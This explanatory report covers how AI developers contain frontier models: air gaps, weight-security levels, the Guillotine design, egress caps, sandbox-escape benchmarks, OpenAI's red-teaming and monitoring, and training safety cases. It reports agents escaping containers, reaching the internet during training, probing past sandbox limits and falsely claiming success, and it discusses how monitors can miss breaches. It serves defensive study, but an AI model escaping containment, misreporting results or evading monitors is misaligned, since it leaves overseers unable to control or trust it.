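A developer that allows filtered internet access relies on systems it doesn't run. An approved website may accept uploads, forward requests or suddenly change its software. A read-only filter helps, but even requesting a page sends the site some information. OpenAI's WebCache gave some workloads this kind of access before July.

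OpenAI's October design belongs to the middle grade. Agents see only copies of outside websites, so the live sites don't have to be trustworthy when an agent browses. The remaining risk lies mainly in the service links. There are few enough of them for engineers to examine closely, but each connects to a real system that may have its own flaws.

An air gap removes those links, so staff have to carry everything in and out, including software updates, new data and results. This slows work down, and an employee who connects the wrong device can undo the isolation. The developer still needs the sandboxes and internal firewalls of the middle grade to separate agents from one another and from other systems inside the environment.

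### A finished model behind an air gap

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs a finished OpenAI model behind an air gap. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at the New Mexico laboratory. The model was o3, one of the company's strongest in 2025. Venado is on a classified network, where researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories can use it.

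This isolation is meant to protect government secrets rather than the outside world from the model, but it also cuts off the public internet. The model is not isolated from everything, because the classified network has its own users and systems.

A training cluster is harder to isolate than a system running a finished model, mainly because more has to change while it runs. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Venado also contains thousands of processors. A finished model's weights are fixed, so staff can bring in the weights and the software to run them, test the installation and then leave it largely alone. Questions come from people already inside the network, and the answers stay there.

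Training continually changes the model's weights and requires sandboxes, graders and a steady supply of tasks. Engineers replace faulty tasks, update software and adjust the run when something goes wrong. A model that only answers questions doesn't need practice tasks or graders, and it needs sandboxes only if the laboratory lets it run code.

Installing a model at a customer's site creates one new risk, because the weights leave the developer's premises and the developer then depends on the customer to guard them. A nuclear weapons laboratory is used to guarding secrets, but few other customers could offer similar protection.

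### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes how strong an attacker a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
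| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state organisations, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations, in their highest-priority operations |

The requirements become stricter at each level, and *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) summarises some of them. From SL2 upwards, the weights stay on servers, with no copies on personal devices. At SL4 and SL5, the model runs using confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine even while processing it.

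To protect against the strongest attackers, RAND also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It did not expect developers to reach SL5, the top security level, quickly or without government help. The proposed *SL5 Standard*, which includes an air-gapped network and weight enclaves, is an attempt to specify that level in detail.

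Much of this work is still to be done. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's most important tasks. They ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

The levels measure protection against theft, so a high level doesn't guarantee hard containment. For example, if a connection is limited to one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte weights file would take about three months, but a harmful command to an outside computer may be only a few hundred characters long and would leave almost instantly. Confidential computing stops other programs from reading the weights but doesn't restrict the model's output.

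OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a June 2024 outline, also concentrated on protecting weights. Later work also covers attacks by the model itself. In the study by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

### The Guillotine proposal

Mickens and colleagues, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, designed Guillotine on the assumption that a powerful model may study its sandbox, by accident or malice, and learn how to escape. Ordinary hypervisors make this easier because they run on the same processor cores as the programs they supervise. They leave traces in caches and other parts of the core, which those programs may be able to detect.

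Guillotine physically separates the model from the hypervisor that controls it. The model's code runs on "model cores" and the hypervisor on "hypervisor cores", each with their own memory. No wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, wipe its caches or switch it off. To prevent the model from rewriting itself, the hypervisor can also stop it from creating new executable code.

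A model core cannot use a network card, a disk or a graphics processor directly. It writes a request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable and writes the result to the same memory. All the model's input and output passes through this channel, so the hypervisor can record or block any of it.

Guillotine also has six levels of isolation for a model that starts to misbehave:

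1. Standard: the model can send and receive data, subject to the hypervisor's checks.
2. Probation: administrators restrict its input or output, or record more of it.
3. Severed: the model loses all input and output, but its cores stay on for inspection.
4. Offline: the machines shut down, and equipment disconnects their network and power cables in a reversible way.
5. Decapitation: equipment damages the cables, so staff must replace them before restarting.
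6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

Seven administrators control the level. Three of them can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five, which makes it harder for a model to get out by persuading a few people. The hypervisor can tighten the level by itself but cannot relax it. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

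Mickens and colleagues published Guillotine as a design, with no prototype or tests. The system would need processors with new hardware features. They also want a formal proof that the hypervisor software is correct, which they concede would take a lot of work. They accept that Guillotine would raise the cost of running a model, but they don't estimate by how much. Graphics processors do most of the computing for large models, and every request to use one would have to go through a hypervisor core.

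Guillotine is designed for a model that has finished training, so it would not by itself solve OpenAI's problem of isolating a cluster where models are still being trained. It isolates the machine that runs the model, whereas OpenAI's sandboxes isolate the machines that carry out a model's commands. A developer that let a model inside Guillotine use tools on other computers would have to isolate those computers as well.

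Guillotine also depends on a detector that recognises misbehaviour and triggers a stricter level. Mickens and colleagues sketch several possible methods for this but treat the detector as a black box that the rest of the system trusts. At the standard level, a model may use the network if the hypervisor approves its requests. Separate processor cores make the hypervisor hard to attack, but they don't help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

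## Controlling what still crosses the boundary

An isolated model is useful only if some things still get in and out. Six crossings are hard to avoid. The table shows a strict way to handle each, based mainly on the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and on controls that Anthropic has described.

| What crosses | Who approves it | What staff can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
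| Software updates and packages (in) | Engineers who test and sign each release | The signature, the source and the test results | The software's authors, and the reviewers' ability to spot hidden flaws |
| Training data (in) | Automated screening, with human reviewers for whatever it flags | File types and known kinds of attack | The screening, which can miss new kinds of attack |
| Staff logins (in) | A second employee, for the most sensitive systems | The device, the security key, the location and the time | The person who logs in |
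| Logs and metrics (out) | The security team, which sets formats and destinations | Volume, format and destination | The programs that write the records and the service that receives them |
| Answers to users (out) | Usually nobody, one by one; the developer sets general limits | Volume, format, and whether the answer came from the expected weights | The content, and the users' judgement |
| Finished weights (out) | Two authorised employees | That the copy is exact, encrypted and going to the right place | Both employees, the carrier and the recipient |

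### Software, data and staff going in

The July breach began in the package service that OpenAI's sandboxes used, where software crossed the boundary. The SL5 draft is much stricter near the weights. Inside a weight enclave, a program runs only if engineers have tested it, signed it cryptographically and put it on an approved list. Nobody can write code in the enclave and run it immediately. A valid signature proves that an authorised person approved this exact file, but not that the file is harmless, so the developer still relies on its reviewers and on the outsiders who wrote the packages.

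The draft also warns that operations that are safe individually may leak data in combination. It suggests either having the chip's built-in software accept only an approved sequence of operations, or restricting the enclave to bundles of operations that engineers have checked as a whole.

Training data is harder to check because a genuine file can still contain text that someone planted to teach a model bad behaviour or get it to ignore its rules. Under the SL5 draft, outside data first goes into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Automated detectors screen it there, and people review what the detectors flag, or a sample of it if there is too much. Staff also record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescreen it when detection improves. According to the draft, even the best detectors available are not good enough against sophisticated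 attackers. An air gap doesn't stop these attacks, because employees carry the data across it themselves.

Staff logins matter most, since an employee with the right permissions can change everything else. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists several checks on them. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Staff use physical security keys, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if a thief uses valid stolen credentials.

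These checks can show who is logging in and from where, but not what that person intends. The SL5 draft therefore adds staff background checks, repeated every 13 to 18 months, and interviews for the most sensitive posts. It leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough to keep out foreign spies without government help.

The weakest login may belong to a supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no weights or customer data. The controls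 on employees' devices did not help because the contractors came in through the suppliers' platform.

### Logs, answers and weights coming out

OpenAI's training cluster still has outside links for logs and metrics. Staff can check these records most easily if each one is a number in a fixed format. A free-text log is riskier because it may quote something the model wrote. Hardware that only lets data flow out can stop outsiders from sending commands back over the same link, but it doesn't restrict what leaves in the logs.

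Metrics can also add up to a lot of data. If 10,000 machines each reported 100 8-byte measurements a minute, they would send out a terabyte in about 87 days. The SL5 draft recommends combining results inside the enclave before sending them, so a developer could export a few averages instead of a million separate readings.

A model sends users too many answers for people to approve each one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting the answers' rate, size and format, and applying a "one-in-one-out" rule that requires every message leaving the server to match an incoming request. A compromised server then can't start a transfer unless someone outside requests it.

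A developer can also check that an answer came from the expected model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, reports a prototype that does this on live traffic. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless error. Such a check can detect tampering with an answer, but it can't show that the answer is true or safe to act on.

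Developers have to move finished weights when they open a new data centre or install a model for a customer. Anthropic blocks staff from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest level of clearance. Transfers too large for the enclave's outgoing connection would travel on encrypted physical media. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. As a speculative workaround, the draft suggests that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day.

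### Anthropic's limits on egress

One way to control egress, meaning data leaving a system or network, is to limit how much can leave. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025 as part of its safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level for models that might substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Many of the more than 100 security controls it described at this level, such as two-person approval, are also used by other security-conscious organisations. Its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" were more unusual because they take advantage of the size of the model weights. They limit how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are stored, so a thief who stays within the limit needs a long time to take them. Heavier traffic stands out, so security systems can block it.

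Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed. The work also helped engineers detect and respond to suspicious traffic, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why.

The egress limits were still in place in 2026. The February risk report lists them first among its notable security controls, as a way to make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August report lists them again, according to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the list without revealing which six, so the public can't tell whether the egress limits have one.

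Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Unlike a bandwidth limit, which caps how much data can leave, this restricts where data can go. Anthropic now applies a similar rule to its own and outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations, where the test sandbox may by default connect only to the model's API.

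The public version of the October roadmap doesn't mention egress limits, although Anthropic removes some details before publication. It reports experiments with air-gapped work and a plan to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's public descriptions of the egress limits give no figure for the permitted rate, so outsiders can't judge how close the company has come to its 2025 aim.

Unlike Anthropic's version, which depends on noticing the theft in time, the limit in the SL5 draft is meant to work even if nobody notices. Hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long. The draft does not specify the rate because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects.

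### How long the weights take to leave

The following figures are illustrative. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. In the worst case, an attacker controls the servers and can fill the whole outgoing channel with pieces of the weights. Each text stream carries 200 bytes, or roughly 50 tokens, per second.

| Outgoing channel | Data per second | Time to send 1 terabyte |
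|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 1 gigabit | About 2.2 hours |
| Slow connection | 1 megabit | About 93 days |
| Public service with 1 million simultaneous streams | 200 megabytes | About 83 minutes |
| Internal service with 100 staff streams | 20 kilobytes | About 19 months |

The slow connection can carry 625 text streams, so a developer with a million simultaneous users would have to turn away more than 99.9% of them.

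A cap on the total volume of data leaving a data centre can stop a patient thief, while a rate limit can only delay one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

The developer of the 1-terabyte model could cap total output at 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the weights. If 100 employees each received a continuous stream for 40 hours a week, they would reach the cap in about eight months, by which time the developer may have a new model. The public service would reach it in just over eight minutes. A total cap can therefore protect the weights of a model that only staff use, but not of one open to the public.

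Internal agents weaken this protection because they produce far more text than staff could read. With 100,000 agents, a terabyte leaves the model's servers in about 14 hours. The text may never leave the company, but in the SL5 design it must leave the weight enclave, because AI models' experiments run outside it. The draft suggests reducing this traffic, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves. A strong model could also write a short plan for an experiment that weaker models outside the enclave carry out.

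*Haiku to Opus* proposes a similar division of labour for answering users. The strongest model would only answer a weaker model's questions, within a strict limit on the number of bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply. This resembles the yes-or-no answers that Babcock and colleagues described as heavy containment.

Text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress legitimate answers and set a lower upload cap. But a thief can also compress the weights. If a quarter of a terabyte were enough for a usable copy, the 19 months in the table would fall to less than five. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. The developer should base its cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, not the size of its own file.

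### When a short answer is enough

Volume caps work only for protecting something large, such as model weights, and not for passwords or encryption keys, which are tiny. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method for detecting stolen data hidden in a model's answers. The method updates its evidence after every answer and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a preset level. In trials on four models, it quickly caught the cruder simulated attacks, but some subtler ones, which leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token, escaped detection for at least 250 answers.

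At an illustrative rate of 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte would need about 270 trillion tokens. Even the public service in the table would take two months to produce that many, compared with 83 minutes to send the weights openly. Checking the content of answers can therefore slow a bulk theft where a volume cap can't. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,000 words of ordinary text.

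An answer can also undermine containment without revealing anything secret, because people act on it. If a model in a sealed room writes a program and an employee runs it on a computer with internet access, the model's code is running on an outside network even though every barrier around the model worked. Similarly, if the model wrongly assures an engineer that a firewall change is safe, the engineer may open a connection that the model could not open itself.

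AI companies routinely use code written by their own models. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These reviews are especially important when a model may have written a change to the systems that contain it.

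Shorter answers reduce this influence but do not remove it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million, and a single "yes" can settle whether a company goes ahead with a risky plan. A model might also try to persuade its guards to let it out, but its influence can spread through ordinary use even if it never tries.

People can limit that influence to the extent that they can check the model's output. They can test a program in another sandbox before using it, and a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof. Advice about business strategy or a research direction is much harder to check, and it may take years to tell whether it was good. All of this checking gets harder as the volume of output grows, as happened with the approvals for Claude Code.

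### Reading rooms and secure facilities

Some outsiders, such as auditors, need more access to a model than sending it requests and reading its answers. Auditors limited to this tend to produce shallow results, as Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish point out in an opinion piece, but a developer that hands over the weights risks a leak. In January 2024, a model that the French company Mistral had shared with a few other companies leaked, apparently through an employee at one of them.

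Volkov and colleagues suggest bringing the auditor to the model, in a secure reading room. Intelligence agencies use such rooms, called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), for secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, armed guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, the auditor can have full access to the weights because carrying them out is impractical. Copying a terabyte by hand at five characters a second would take more than 6,000 years.

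A locked-down laptop is a cheaper alternative. It has a screen and keyboard but no USB ports or printer connection, and it only connects the auditor to the company's research system. Because it relies on a network link, it isolates the model less completely than a room that contains all the necessary hardware.

The SL5 draft would extend the idea from single rooms to whole workplaces, including remote offices, with encrypted links between sites. Every entrance would have two sets of interlocking doors so nobody could slip in behind an authorised person. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and they would escort everyone else. All equipment would be wired, with any wireless parts removed or disabled. The draft also calls for heavy shielding around the computers that process the weights, partly because an advanced model might be able to send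 signals through their electromagnetic emissions, which would be a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

Volkov and colleagues think reading rooms could easily be worth their cost in cities and universities with many AI researchers, but they haven't done the calculation. They don't know whether working in one would reduce auditors' productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. A room for auditing a frontier model also needs a lot of computing hardware, or a secure connection to it.

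Closed facilities can also prevent the developer from seeing how its model is used. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version of its model, to US national security agencies. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from government-accredited networks. In its February report, Anthropic said it did not monitor how they used the model.

Auditors can't take notes or storage devices out of the reading room, but an audit has little value unless its findings reach other people. Somebody has to check the written report for secrets before it leaves. The developer could use this check to remove criticism too, but if the auditor does it instead, the developer has to trust the auditor to recognise what is sensitive.

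## Testing and monitoring the boundary

After building an isolated environment, a developer has to decide whether it is secure enough for the model that will run inside. Several kinds of evidence can inform that decision, but most of them establish something narrower than whether the model can get out.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the design and settings | Which connections the rules allow | Flaws in the software that enforces the rules, and later changes to the settings |
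| Formal proof | That a modelled boundary enforces a rule whatever the model outputs | Any path that the formal model omits |
| Benchmark | How well a model exploits known weaknesses under fixed conditions | Whether the developer's own system has those weaknesses, or others |
| Red-teaming of the real system | Particular weaknesses in that system | Weaknesses that the testers missed |
| Live monitoring | Suspicious behaviour during real work | Behaviour that the detectors don't recognise, and harm done before anyone stops it |

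In red-teaming, a system's owner or invited testers deliberately try to break its defences. One successful escape proves that the boundary can be breached, because a single open path is enough. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the boundary holds, and its strength depends on who made the attempt, what they knew about the system and how long they tried.

### SandboxEscapeBench

The main public benchmark for escapes is SandboxEscapeBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and researchers at Oxford released in March 2026. Their paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measures how often an agent can break out of a container.

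To make the test safe, the designers run the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. They place a file containing a secret string in the virtual machine, where the agent can't read it without leaving the container. An agent that submits the right string has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine. Checking for the exact string also means the testers don't have to rely on the agent's own report. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrongly reported success in 87% of its failed attempts.

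The public version has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the designers added deliberately. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs an individual container or in its settings, and six are in the kernel. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, and two more experts checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take a specialist less than half an hour. The hardest should take an experienced professional one to two hours, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* The institute also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

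The agent knows that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. It has no need for stealth, since no monitoring system is watching. In the original study, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The paper gives overall success rates for five of them:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
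|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 16% | 9–24% |

Success rates fell steeply as difficulty rose, which the averages don't show. The large models escaped reliably at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve the kind of careless settings common in real systems. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5.

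GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. They also found that it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and that about 46% of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal. Some of the gap may therefore come from refusing or stopping early rather than from lack of skill. When that happens in a containment test, a low score is weak evidence of what the model could do with full effort.

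Success also rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens an agent could use. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The researchers warn that this pattern is an average over many weaknesses, and that an agent that fails with one token budget may still succeed with a larger one.

The paper needed an update within two months of its first release. The new tests covered GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, this time with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Each model made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, while the other models each failed between 30 and 32.

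The model may be more capable than even those 14 failures suggest. In all of them the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent broke it while attempting an exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's session. That is reasonable if somebody is monitoring the system, but a more careful attempt might have worked.

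The update compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which came out less than five months earlier. The 56% is higher than the 49% in the table, but it matches solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is how the paper scores Mythos Preview. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens. This hardly matters to a defender, since an agent in real use may also have a large token budget.

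The benchmark's designers planted a known weakness in every container, so Mythos Preview's perfect score shows only that it can exploit a weakness that is present. A well-maintained container may not have one. The benchmark also excludes escapes from virtual machines, leaks through shared hardware and attempts to persuade staff. Still, the result means that developers can no longer count on a model failing to exploit a known flaw that somebody forgot to patch. The paper advises developers to treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default, and cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor should be the minimum.

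The benchmark's development gives a better idea of how easily such holes appear. Models found four unintended ways to reach the secret string, some through the outer virtual machine, even though the designers were specialists building a small system for exactly this purpose. The designers closed all four paths and then read the records of successful escapes to look for more.

### OpenAI's red-teaming in October 2026

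SandboxEscapeBench tests models against a standard set of weaknesses. A developer has to attack its own system to find the weaknesses in it. OpenAI did this before it published its new training environment on 23 October 2026, using its strongest models as attackers and a large amount of computing power.

OpenAI gave the agents source code and configuration details. An outside intruder would not normally start with these, but a model in training may learn a good deal about its surroundings over thousands of tasks, and the results of a test that relies on the attacker's ignorance no longer hold once the attacker learns something. SandboxEscapeBench offers some evidence on how much such knowledge helps. Telling the agents which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, but barely improved GPT-5's except when its token budget was small.

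Some of OpenAI's tests assumed that an earlier layer had already failed. For example, an agent might start outside the virtual machine that was supposed to hold it and try to get further. One reason to test this way is that more attacks reach the later layers. If a virtual machine stops 99% of attacks, only about 10 of every 1,000 that start inside it reach the firewall behind it, and those 10 could miss a serious flaw. If the attacks start outside the virtual machine, all 1,000 test the firewall.

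The agents found weaknesses in several layers. According to the summary in DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), they exploited software vulnerabilities, got into restricted networks and developed ways of communicating. Communication between agents undermines the independence that OpenAI's layers rely on, because one agent's discovery becomes available to the rest.

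The exercise is stronger evidence than a benchmark because it examined the real system, and OpenAI deserves credit for looking hard and publishing what it found. But the findings support two opposite conclusions. OpenAI can say that the weaknesses it fixed are gone. A sceptic can reply that the environment still had weaknesses in more than one layer, even though it was newly hardened and people who knew they were facing capable models had built it after a serious breach.

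Testers can estimate how many weaknesses remain with a method that software engineers use to count faults and borrowed from ecologists, who use it to count fish in a lake. Two teams search independently. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same weaknesses, as two groups of agents running on the same model probably would.

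This is one reason to want testers with different habits. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would work with OpenAI's staff to attack its defences, though they would still use OpenAI's models.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the fixes are in place and the next round of red-teaming finds no way out. The simplest interpretation is statistical. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, a developer can say that the chance of escape per attempt is probably below 1%.

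A 1% chance of escape per attempt would allow about 1,000 escapes over 100,000 attempts during training. To bring the upper limit down to one expected escape, the developer would need about 300,000 test attempts without an escape. Attempts typically cost a dollar each in the first SandboxEscapeBench study, so a frontier company could afford that many at that price, though attempts with much larger budgets would cost far more.

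The calculation also assumes that future attempts resemble the ones in the test, which they won't if the model has changed. In the original SandboxEscapeBench results, nine models failed the hardest tasks every time. This was evidence about those models on that budget, not proof that the tasks were beyond AI. Running the tests ten times as often with the same models would have narrowed the confidence interval without making it any more accurate for Mythos Preview.

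Newer models may also be more likely to try to act outside a sandbox. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the sandbox's limits. A newer model, which could work towards a goal for much longer, often kept going and looked for ways around those limits. Tests on the earlier models would not have revealed this tendency, even if those models had the necessary skills.

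A developer can reduce the problem by giving the testers advantages that the contained model should not have, such as source code, a larger budget or a starting point past the first barrier. If these testers still fail, the boundary has some margin against a stronger model. The developer can also repeat the tests with each new model version. Neither method shows how large the margin has to be, and nobody has a reliable way to convert access to source code into months of model progress.

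### Monitoring as a second line

Since testing can't rule out an escape, developers also monitor models while the models are running. Before the July breach, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs in which models used tools. Its August policy, set out in *Pacing model development*, requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. For Astra, the policy requires monitoring of all use with tools.

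The system works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power. They examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.
3. If the concern holds up, the system issues an alert. OpenAI's target is 30 minutes from when the monitoring first picks up the activity.
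4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If the rule instead required proof of a breach before stopping, the model could keep running for days while staff investigated an ambiguous case.

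The stages exist because a detector that uses little computing power raises too many false alarms for people to handle, while investigating everything thoroughly would use too much. Even the staged system uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. If the first detectors flag 1% of a developer's million harmless sessions, and the investigators clear 99% of those 10,000 cases, staff have to look at 100. But each stage can also miss real breaches. If each of the two stages recognises 95% of them, and their misses are unrelated, about 90% of breaches reach a person.

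The two half-hour limits add up to an hour before anyone has to pause a run, and pausing takes more time. In November OpenAI described a central system for that last step, called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The stop takes effect in the systems that run the model, so researchers don't each have to build a stop button into their programs. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output. The 35 seconds come from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

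If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system also pages the security team and stops the work automatically, so staff no longer decide whether to stop it. By November the company was monitoring all inference by its frontier models in research, under a wider rule than the one in August.

The 35-second stop time starts when a person or the automatic system gives the instruction, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. On 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case 3 minutes later. The work stopped 2.5 hours after that. If this was a highest-priority alert, the response took several times as long as the August rule allows. A faster stop mechanism would shorten such a delay only if the mechanism caused it.

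The amount of harm agents can do in the remaining time depends on how many are running. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem about fluid flow. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 3.6 million in an hour. Most would be harmless steps in a task, but a command sent to an outside computer can't be recalled. Monitoring is therefore much better at ending a long intrusion, like the one in July, than at preventing a brief one.

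Containment also depends on being able to tell what a model is doing. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests this during training and before release, and that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Monitoring is becoming harder because newer models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, as AISI reported in December 2026.

### Safety cases for training

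A developer with test results, design documents and monitoring records still has to explain what they show together. Other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reader can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports, and what would follow if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

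*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed the method for AI companies two years earlier. Under the proposal, developers would explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Including development was important for containment because a case written only for a model's release would come too late if the model got out during training.

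OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026, while training of its most capable models was on hold after the incident eight days before. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of cases in which a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Including investigations is unusual, and it is useful because an investigation can show that an assumption in an earlier safety case was false, while new tests might never check that assumption.

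OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim that its present documents meet that standard. It doubts that AI developers can currently match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft designers can also test the aircraft that will fly, whereas in reinforcement learning the weights change throughout the run. By the end, the safety case may concern a noticeably different model from the one the developer tested at the start.

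### A worked example: "no path to the internet"

Suppose a developer claims, before starting a training run, that the agents in it have no path to the internet. The cluster has outside links for logs, metrics and identity checks, as OpenAI's does, so the developer has to show that the agents can't use them. The case might have four parts.

1. Code written by the agents can connect only to a short list of internal services. The evidence is the network settings, plus automatic attempts to connect from inside the sandbox to everything that is not on the list.
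2. None of the listed services will carry an agent's request to the outside. The evidence is a review of what each service does and what it can reach.
3. There is no other route that a capable attacker would find. The evidence is a clean round of red-teaming after the developer has fixed earlier findings.
4. If an agent gets out anyway, the developer will stop it quickly. The evidence is the record of past alerts, along with drills in which staff stage a breach and measure the response.

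The second part of the argument makes the assumption most likely to be false, which is that a service will do only what it is supposed to do, even when an agent attacks it. A review of the service doesn't establish this, because it describes the service's intended behavior.

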